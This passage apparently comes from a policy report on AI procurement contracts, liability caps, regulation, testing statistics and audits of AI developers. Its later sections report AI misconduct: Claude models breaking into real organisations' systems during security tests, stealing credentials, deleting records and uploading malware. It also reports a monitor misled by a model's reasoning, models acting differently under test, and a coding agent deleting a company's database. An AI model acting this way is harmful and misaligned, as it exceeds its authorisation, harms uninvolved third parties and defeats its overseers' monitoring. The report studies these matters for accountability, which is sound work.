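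Nvidia's argument is sound for a clause about data security, which GSA's clause had become by June, because a company that never receives the government's data cannot leak it. The argument is weak for safety, because the developer is often the only company that can correct the model's behaviour. Palantir's objection strengthens the case for binding developers, since Palantir admits that the platform in the middle cannot control the model. Together, the two objections leave responsibility for the model's behaviour only with a contractor that says it cannot control the model.

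Other terms changed in both directions:

- The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The March draft had asked for "commercial efforts", and the June version, in Crowell & Moring's account, for contractors to "ensure" compliance. The Business Software Alliance had asked GSA to return to commercially reasonable efforts.
- Most of the language on political neutrality has gone.
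- The contractor must use best efforts to conduct due diligence on its AI subcontractors. The June version simply required due diligence.
- The cap on decommissioning costs is 25% of the affected order.
- The government may suspend use of a model at any time. In June it could do so only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem.
- The seven-day notice of weaker safeguards remains.

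Suppose the hospital places a one-year order for $400,000 and spends $250,000 on removing the tool after the government terminates for cause. The contractor owes only $100,000, because GSA caps its liability for that cost at a quarter of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic cap most of their ordinary liability at twelve months' fees, which here would be $400,000. The caps are not strictly comparable, since GSA's covers only one kind of cost, but it is striking that the US government accepted a lower cap than ordinary customers get.

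### Dilution or ordinary drafting

In the private-label mortgage market, sellers weakened their promises deal by deal, and investors struggled to see which deals had the weaker wording. The history of GSA's clause is less worrying because GSA published its drafts, took comments and produced one text for everyone. A hospital administrator can look up what the clause requires without comparing it with hundreds of others.

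Some of the weakened promises were also bad ones. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text gave officials less room to use the clause as a political weapon. A promise that nobody can define gives a supplier little guidance on what to do differently and mainly gives the buyer an excuse to terminate the contract.

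Lawyers for any two large organisations would have arrived at something like the trade-secret exception, the new definitions and the right to cure. The cap is dilution in the sense used here, though the remedy it weakens never covered much. The change that matters for safety is the loss of the developer's own flow-down clause. For about three months, the country's largest civilian purchasing agency proposed to bind model developers by name, regardless of who held the data, but it then dropped the proposal. Contractors must still give the government the same notices about weakened safeguards, but a developer outside the clause has no matching duty to notify the contractor.

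Even the June version would not have required developers to promise much about safety. Its duties mostly covered the risks GSA was concerned about, which were who could see the government's data and which countries could influence the model.

GSA's bargaining position was weaker than its size suggests, because contractors warned that they might sell to agencies by routes outside GSA, and agencies wanted the products. But a seller that stays in GSA's catalogue cannot easily choose which terms to accept. Crowell & Moring noted that when GSA planned to add the March draft to the catalogue, it intended to give existing suppliers 60 days to accept the change.

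The clause may have some influence beyond government. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy its combination of advance notice, access to the replacement model and a chance to test it, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. Two weeks of running the old and new transcription models on the same recordings would help the hospital more than a refund after the new one had failed. It would also cost a developer less to offer other buyers a period with both models available if it already does so for the government.

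### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

One provision of GSA's March draft would have made models less restricted. It gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", which include a developer's usage policy. The June version limited the licence to the work described in the contract but, as Letson and colleagues point out, kept the ban on refusals. Neither draft required a developer to retrain its model.

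The draft appeared just after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was in use on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would agree if it could keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

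The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do with data the government can lawfully buy.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its products in defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said it had kept similar limits by writing existing law into the contract and controlling how it deployed the models.

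Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the order to agencies and the supply-chain label. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, based on a different statute. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defence contracts but could again sell to other agencies. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its model.

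The hypothesis is based on the assumption that a buyer with more power will get a safer model. The Pentagon had about as much power as a buyer can have, and it used that power to remove limits. In the deterrence formula, L is the buyer's own loss. The Pentagon loses a great deal if a model refuses an order in the middle of an operation, but it may lose nothing from surveillance that harms the people watched, unless a court or Congress intervenes.

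The Pentagon still had every reason to care about some aspects of safety, such as whether a model identifies targets correctly and keeps secrets. A buyer can press for this kind of reliability while also pressing for fewer restrictions on use. GSA did both in one document, asking for notice of weakened safeguards and forbidding refusals based on the supplier's policies.

The dispute also shows what a buyer can and can't achieve by threatening to stop buying. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could cut a lender off from its main market by refusing its loans. The Pentagon's contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, so Anthropic could afford to lose it, which is presumably why the government used a label that would also affect other customers. The threat did not change Anthropic's terms, but it did get the Pentagon a supplier with terms it preferred, because another developer was ready to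 sell.

### Banks that may not sign without certain terms

A bank has less power over an AI developer than the Pentagon does, but in Europe the law requires some of the contract terms that the bank would otherwise have to negotiate. Under UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules, a firm remains fully responsible for work that it outsources. If the work is critical or important, the firm must have a written agreement that requires the supplier to disclose any development that could seriously affect the supplier's performance. The firm, its auditors and the FCA must have effective access to the relevant data and to the supplier's premises. The firm must also be able to end the arrangement without damaging its service to customers.

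The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more detailed. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies, and it lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. When the technology supports a critical or important function, the list includes:

- service levels with precise numerical targets;
- notice of anything that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them;
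- rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm, for a third party it appoints and for its regulator;
- tested plans for emergencies, and security measures that suit the firm's own obligations;
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere.

Suppose a bank in Dublin wants to use a language model to help decide loan applications, and the function counts as critical. The bank could not lawfully rely on Anthropic's standard terms alone, because they contain no audit right. It would need an addendum or have to buy the model some other way.

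Banks can also rent a model through an intermediary, usually a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer financial customers contract addenda written to match DORA and similar rules. These companies had worked with earlier outsourcing rules for years before language models arrived. A bank that rents a model through one of them may therefore get audit and exit rights against the cloud company without asking the developer for any. Those rights cover the service that the cloud company runs. An inspector might confirm that the servers are secure and that the bank can retrieve its data, but learn nothing about how the developer tested the model.

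DORA makes the cloud company pay attention to its own suppliers, because the bank must know about subcontractors that support an important function and assess the risk they create. Whether a model's developer counts as such a subcontractor depends on what it does. If the developer only licensed the model and does not run it, the cloud company can argue that it has not subcontracted any service. GSA's final clause has a similar gap.

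European regulators can also supervise technology suppliers directly, without relying on banks' contracts. In November 2025 they placed 19 suppliers under direct supervision as critical to the financial system. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A listed supplier that refuses to hand over information can face a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. No bank could negotiate a penalty like that into a contract, and banks don't have to sue to enforce it.

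The financial rules set no standard for how a model behaves. Regulators wrote them after years of worry about outages and cyberattacks, and a bank can comply with all of them while using a model that gives bad advice. The numerical targets could include an error rate as well as hours of uptime, but DORA does not require one, and uptime is much easier for a supplier to measure.

American banks face looser requirements. In April 2026, federal regulators issued model risk guidance on how banks should test and control their models, but it excludes generative AI. A bank's customers can still sue it over a bad loan decision, and separate guidance from 2023 tells banks to consider audit rights, performance measures and termination terms when dealing with any supplier. But that guidance is advisory, so a developer can refuse these terms without putting the bank in breach of a rule.

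#### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as setters of AI terms

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the buyers with the longest record of enforcing promises, now set governance terms for lenders that use AI to make or manage the loans they buy. Lenders must accept these terms to keep selling to the two companies. They have good reason to take the terms seriously, because their existing promises about each loan still apply no matter how they prepared the file.

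Suppose a lender's AI tool misreads payslips and gets the income wrong on ten loans of $300,000 each. The lender has broken its promise to Fannie Mae that the loan data were true, just as if a clerk had made the mistake. If Fannie Mae makes the lender buy back all ten loans and the lender can resell them for $2.4 million, it loses $600,000. If the tool costs $60,000 a year and the supplier caps its liability at twelve months' fees, the lender can recover at most a tenth of its loss from the supplier.

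The first half of the hypothesis holds here. The lender bears a real loss, somebody checks for the breach, and the payment is due whether or not the lender was careless. Such a lender will want a tool that reads payslips correctly and might pay extra for one. But the terms bind only the lender, not the company that built the tool or the one that trained the model under it. To reach the model developer, the lender's demand must pass through a contract with the toolmaker that caps liability, and then perhaps through a second such contract between the toolmaker and the developer.

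### European duties that bind the developer directly

The EU's AI Act has two provisions about what companies higher up the supply chain owe those lower down. They apply at different times.

One provision of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness, to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical help. The rules on high-risk systems, which include this duty, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a credit-scoring company can ask a model developer for such an agreement, but this provision doesn't oblige the developer to accept.

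The other provision has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations for those companies to meet their own duties. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

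OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the voluntary code of practice that spells out this duty. Signatories agree to answer a downstream company's request for further information within 14 days in most cases. The software company that sells the transcription tool can use this right regardless of its size or spending, because the right depends on the company's place in the supply chain.

The documents must describe, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its permitted uses, the size and format of its inputs, and the source of its training data. They do not have to include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which the developers of the most powerful models report to the Commission's AI Office. The regulator therefore gets better safety information than the customer does. That makes sense if the regulator is to do the enforcing, but it leaves a customer with little evidence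 for a claim of its own.

A developer that supplies false documentation risks a fine from the Commission. The contract and national law determine whether the developer also owes the customer money. The Act therefore does more to make a developer's promises informative than to deter breaches through damages.

#### Model clauses for public buyers

Public bodies in Europe can also use model clauses for buying AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission wrote the clauses, based on terms developed by the city of Amsterdam, and updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier, among other things, to run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and let the buyer audit its compliance. A lighter version covers other systems.

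Developers' standard terms contain no process warranties like these, and GSA's clause contains almost none. A city that bought a welfare-fraud system on these terms could demand to see how the supplier had checked for discrimination. The Dutch tax authority's failure with its own model shows that discrimination is a real risk.

The clauses are voluntary, so a supplier can decline them and a hurried buyer can leave them out. They also cover only matters specific to AI, and leave payment, liability and most remedies to the main contract. A city could obtain an excellent promise about risk management and then sign a main contract that caps damages for breaking it at a few thousand euros. A buyer that wants to make suppliers more careful needs to negotiate the promise and the cap together.

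### Why some terms reached developers and others stopped

Legal requirements made the most difference. European developers' customers have a right to model documentation by law rather than through negotiation, and the right is the same for small and large companies. DORA instead requires the buyer to demand audit rights. That can also work, because every bank in the EU must ask for the same thing, so a supplier that refuses cannot turn to a less demanding bank. No such rule binds software companies, so one that spends months negotiating for better testing may lose ground to competitors that spend the time on something else.

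Mandatory terms bind only the companies their wording includes, however. DORA's terms tend to reach only the cloud company because the law applies to services that support a bank's operations. GSA's apply only to companies that handle government data. In both cases, the lawyers focused on data and infrastructure, where the buyer had run into trouble before, so the terms may not cover a developer that only supplies the model.

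Standard wording helped mainly by making agreement easier. A developer can review one GSA clause or one DORA addendum and use the result with hundreds of customers. It also needs to object only once. The trade groups that wrote to GSA over the summer changed the terms for the whole catalogue, whereas mortgage sellers had to win the same concessions contract by contract. A standard text written in public is easier to compare and enforce, but it also gives a well-organised industry a single place to apply pressure.

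Buyers' size gave them less leverage than one might expect. The US government could not keep its own flow-down clause for developers, and the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop two exceptions. Large buyers mostly gained the ability to check models themselves. GSA may test a model at any time with questions that nobody else has seen, which is useful even though the damages clause is weak.

AI buyers differ most in how easily they can leave a supplier. The Pentagon had another developer ready within hours. A bank with a tested exit plan can move in months. A hospital whose software company has built everything around one model will be slow to use its right to terminate, and the developer knows it. Leaving also punishes a supplier only for faults the buyer has noticed, so testing matters a good deal.

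## Tests and audits as proof of a broken safety promise

How much a buyer can prove depends on what the developer promised. The table gives invented wording for three warranties that the software company behind the hospital's transcription tool might ask a model developer to sign.

| Warranty | Sample wording | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | "On the agreed drug-name test, the Model will make a dangerous error in no more than one recording in a million." | Test results |
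| Safety framework | "Developer has followed its published safety framework, in the version attached as Schedule B, in training and releasing the Model." | The developer's internal records |
| Known misbehaviour | "Developer knows of no occasion, in testing or in use, on which the Model took a seriously harmful action that nobody had authorised, except those listed in Schedule C." | An incident, and proof that the developer knew of it |

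As in the mortgage cases, the promise the buyer can test for itself should be cheaper to enforce than the process warranty about the framework.

### A failure rate on an agreed test

Suppose the developer runs the model on n recordings and finds no dangerous errors. A model that rarely fails could pass a short test by luck. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes no dangerous errors on n recordings is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

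Three hundred trials without a failure support a promise of at most one failure in 100. Supporting a promise of at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. A hospital that makes 500 recordings a day would need more than 16 years to produce three million, and a doctor checking one transcript a minute would need 50,000 hours to read them. A thousand hospitals recording at that rate would produce three million in six days, but someone would still have to pay for the checking.

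Disproving a very strong promise can take much less work than supporting it. If a model makes one dangerous error per million recordings, as promised, the chance of seeing any in 10,000 trials is about 1%. A hospital that planned a test of 10,000 recordings and found one such error would have strong evidence of a breach. The hospital must set the size of the test in advance, because among thousands of customers someone will eventually see an error by chance, and that error alone would not prove that the rate is higher than promised.

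A small test will also miss most moderate breaches. If the model fails ten times as often as promised, 10,000 trials have only about a 10% chance of producing an error. If the buyer ran 300,000 trials and treated two or more errors as a breach, it would catch that model about 80% of the time and wrongly flag a compliant one about 4% of the time. MBIA's expert could rely on a sample of 400 loans because about half of the pool was defective.

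A buyer may therefore do better with a weaker promise that it can afford to check. If the developer promises an error rate of one in 1,000, seven or more errors in 3,000 recordings would be good evidence of a breach. All of this arithmetic assumes the trials are independent, and playing the same few recordings thousands of times reveals little more than playing them once.

### When the model or the setting changes

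Three million clean trials are evidence only about the version of the model that was tested. An update may fix one fault and introduce another. The update in the earlier example, for instance, garbled medical terms for doctors with certain accents. Strictly speaking, each new version needs its own three million trials, so a developer that updates its model every month would have to run that many every month.

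If somebody has already checked the old version's transcripts, the buyer has less to check. It can run both versions on the same recordings and check only the transcripts that differ. If 0.1% of three million differ, the doctor has 3,000 transcripts to read, which takes 50 hours. The developer would have to keep the old version running for a while after the new one appears, as the June draft of the US government's AI clause would have required.

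The contract also has to define "the Model". If the term means one fixed version, the promise lapses at the next update. If it means whichever version the developer is currently supplying, the promise covers versions nobody has tested yet, and a cautious developer will ask for a less strict numerical threshold.

A test can be accurate and still mislead a buyer whose recordings are different. Suppose the model fails once in a million ordinary recordings but once in 1,000 when the speaker has a particular accent. The agreed test includes no speakers with that accent, while 2% of the hospital's recordings do. The hospital's failure rate is then

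(0.98 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.02 × 1/1,000) ≈ 21 in a million

That is 21 times the promised rate, yet the developer has kept its promise, because the promise covers only the agreed test. The hospital could make the test more like actual use by drawing recordings at random from its own wards, running them through its own prompts and software, and replacing them regularly so that the developer cannot train the model on them. But if the hospital later lets the model order drugs as well as write down their names, a transcription test will no longer measure the most serious harm. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

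### Following a published safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's public account of the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The sample warranty attaches a dated version of the framework because the developer can rewrite it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

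The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for abandoning a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when models improve month by month, but a developer that refuses to freeze its policy for one customer could at least promise that customer notice of any weakening and a right to end the contract.

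Even with the text fixed, the buyer would need to know what happened inside the company. The best public evidence of what an outsider could find out comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

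The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

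Two further METR reports in November drew on much more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. This is close to the kind of finding a buyer would need, but "plausible" is probably not enough, because the party alleging a breach in a civil case generally has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred.

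The buyer would also struggle to check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. This helps a customer decide whether to buy, but a court would want the evidence itself.

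A developer can also follow a framework but do the work badly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. If Anthropic had promised customers only to publish a risk report, it would still have kept that promise.

In other cases the developer may not know that it has fallen short. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If it had promised in a contract to keep those filters working, it would have been in breach for most of a year, and no customer could have known.

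In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible, rather than check these claims. Her argument counts heavily against the framework warranty as drafted, but less against narrower promises. For example, the developer's records should show whether "Developer ran the tests in Schedule B on this version before 1 June" is true.

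### What a formal audit could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a larger system of checks, in which outside auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

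| Level | What the auditors could establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly facts about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
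| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of the company's systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the levels of auditing that are feasible, a developer that tried to deceive its auditors might succeed. Honest mistakes, such as a filter that nobody switched on, should be easier to find.

According to the proposal, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software and its users change. The proposal would therefore attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically once those conditions no longer held. Such changes matter a great deal to a hospital deciding whether today's model is safe, but less to one claiming damages, because an accurate finding that the developer skipped a test in March is still true in December.

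A contract could therefore provide a remedy based on the auditor's finding. If the auditor reported that the developer had not followed its framework, the software company could end the contract and get a refund without having to prove the breach again. Establishing what the audit report says would cost much less than proving whether the developer followed its process.

An audit trigger would also give the developer a financial reason to influence the report. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review and did not use it, but a developer would be much more tempted to veto a report if publishing it meant refunding thousands of customers. Developers that now let reviewers in voluntarily might stop. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them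 less dependent on the companies they audit. A contract with an audit trigger would need these protections, along with a duty to admit the auditor and a ban on vetoes.

Outside evaluators are gaining more access to AI developers without such contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have.

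*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that business customers will demand audits. The outside security reports that developers already give these customers are a partial precedent, but they deal with a danger that hurts customers directly, unlike many of the dangers in a safety framework. The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and that insurance rules encourage audits. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and would gain from the demand it predicts.

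### What customers could have claimed over the Claude incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The table combines Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) with a longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

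| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted records | The model carried on after recognising that the system was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | PyPI's security systems removed the software after about an hour |
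| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in depth |

#### Who found out, and how long it took

The people harmed had no part in the tests, and the first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them in its own transcripts, which it searched only because a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day, notified the companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April.

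The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it that August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, before the reviewers had started work. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In March, between the break-in and its discovery, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The review mentioned misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed (METR, 2026). METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). The January break-in doesn't contradict that reasoning, because it involved an earlier version in a test, but it shows that a reviewer can know a developer's documents well and still be unaware of events that the developer has overlooked.

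#### Whether a warranty would have paid

Anthropic's standard terms, which promise nothing about safety testing, would almost certainly have given customers no claim.

The sample warranty on known misbehaviour would not have helped much either. If a customer had signed it for Opus 4.7 after the four runs but before Anthropic began its search, the warranty would have been true, because Anthropic did not know about the runs. Removing the words "Developer knows of" would have made it false, but even that stricter wording would probably not have covered the early version of Opus 4.6 or the research model, because the customer had bought neither.

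The customer would then have had to show a loss. Anthropic ran the tests on systems with no access to customer data, so its customers lost nothing directly, and L in the deterrence formula was zero for them. The models also ran without the safeguards that customers get, and Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The companies that did suffer a loss had no warranty to enforce. Only a fixed payment or a right to leave would have given the customer a useful remedy.

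A narrow process warranty would have suited these events better. If Anthropic had promised to confirm before each test that the environment had no route to the internet, the misconfiguration would have been strong evidence of a breach. Anthropic lists careful checks of this kind among the steps that could have prevented the incidents.

A warranty that pays out when the developer discovers misbehaviour gives the developer a financial reason not to look for it. Anthropic chose to scan 481 million transcripts, but a company that owed every customer a refund for each incident might have searched less thoroughly. A better clause would require regular searches and penalise late disclosure. Anthropic published the first three incidents six days after identifying them, so it would have met even a seven-day deadline.

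The developer's account can also change. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was reckless and misaligned. If "serious misbehaviour" depends on the developer's judgement, a warranty might cover an event in September that it did not cover in July. The contract should instead define the event by what happened, such as a model entering a system without the system owner's permission.

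An honest developer could not sign the warranty today without listing many exceptions. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results carry over to real conditions, but it knows of the behaviour. The list of exceptions might be more useful to a buyer than the promise, because the buyer could see which uses to avoid.

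The UK government's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found a further incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search had found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two counts cover different models and different degrees of harm, and the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Still, a customer could have learned almost nothing about the failure rate in the institute's runs from a warranted rate based on Anthropic's.

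Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside testers, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No customer is known to have brought a claim, so publicity, regulators and the company's own concern are more likely explanations for these changes than contracts.

### Keeping the evidence

Mortgage investors could prove breaches years later because the loan files still existed, but they could not rerun a loan officer's decision. Investigators of an AI failure can sometimes read the records and also rerun the decision. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could read what the models had done months earlier. It could also restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, change the evidence in front of it and see whether it acted differently. A developer can do this only if it has kept the model,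 and an outsider also needs the developer's permission.

Aviation software shows that an industry can keep such records routinely. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a standard, DO-178C, that requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets aviation authorities audit it. An AI contract with similar aims would have to preserve at least these records:

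| Record | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|
| The exact model version behind each output, with the prompts, tools and filters in use | Which model failed, and in what set-up |
| A working copy of each version the customer used | Whether the failure recurs, and how often |
| Every safety test, including failed and abandoned runs, with inputs, raw outputs and scoring | Whether the developer ran the promised test and reported it honestly |
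| Transcripts and network logs from testing, including those that outside testers hold | Whether a model escaped or caused harm during a test |
| Each version of the safety framework, with records of decisions and exceptions | Whether the developer followed the rules in force at the time |
| A dated register of incidents | When the developer knew |

The customer has to keep records too, because only the hospital can preserve the original recording and the doctor's corrections, and privacy rules may prevent the developer from holding either. To show later that nobody has altered a recording, the hospital could send the developer a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited the recording.

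Six years, New York's time limit for contract claims, is a sensible minimum for both sides to keep these records. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost only $3,600 to store for six years at $25 per terabyte per month. Keeping suitable hardware and software available to run the model would cost more, and the developer would have to protect every stored copy from theft.

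Even with a complete log, the parties can dispute why a model acted as it did. Anthropic relied heavily on the models' written reasoning in its July account and acknowledged in its September assessment that this had been a mistake. It also found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A contract avoids much of this difficulty if breach depends on what the model did, such as entering a system or deleting a record.

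The buyer also needs a right to use the records, since the developer holds most of them. An independent expert could examine them under a duty of confidentiality once the buyer produced some evidence of a breach. If the developer lost or deleted a record it had promised to keep, the contract could include a presumption that the record would have proved the buyer's case. Without that presumption, a developer facing a large claim might be better off having kept no records.

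## Disputes, insurance and whether an AI developer could pay

No business customer is publicly known to have won damages from a major AI developer because a model behaved unsafely, and very few have tried. In the closest attempt, from July 2026, a Californian business owner accused OpenAI of misrepresenting how reliable ChatGPT was for business and legal advice, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). The claim concerns how OpenAI described its product and involves no negotiated safety warranty.

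Other businesses have sued without relying on a customer's contract. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to reopen a case she had settled with the insurer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Consumers and businesses also sued OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel over a data breach, and OpenAI asked the court to send the plaintiffs to individual arbitration, Alston Privacy reports.

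Arbitration is usually private, which helps explain why there are so few public cases. Developers may have paid some customers without anyone else knowing. A secret payment can still make the developer that pays it more careful, but other developers can't learn from it.

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire customer database of a small software company, PocketOS, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS recovered the data within days, The Independent reported. Otherwise, it would have had to work out how much of the loss was due to Anthropic's model, to Cursor's software and to Railway's service, which let one command erase the backups.

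### Delta against CrowdStrike

The best guide to how a large claim might go is Delta Air Lines' dispute with CrowdStrike over ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, reset 40,000 servers by hand and put its losses at over $500 million, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. A bad update to a widely used AI model could likewise reach every customer at once.

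Delta's contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit damages on any surviving claims to "single-digit millions". An award of $5 million would cover 1% of Delta's claimed loss.

Delta is trying to avoid the cap by proving gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update "without minimal testing" and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let this claim proceed, noting that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She also allowed a computer trespass claim, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates.

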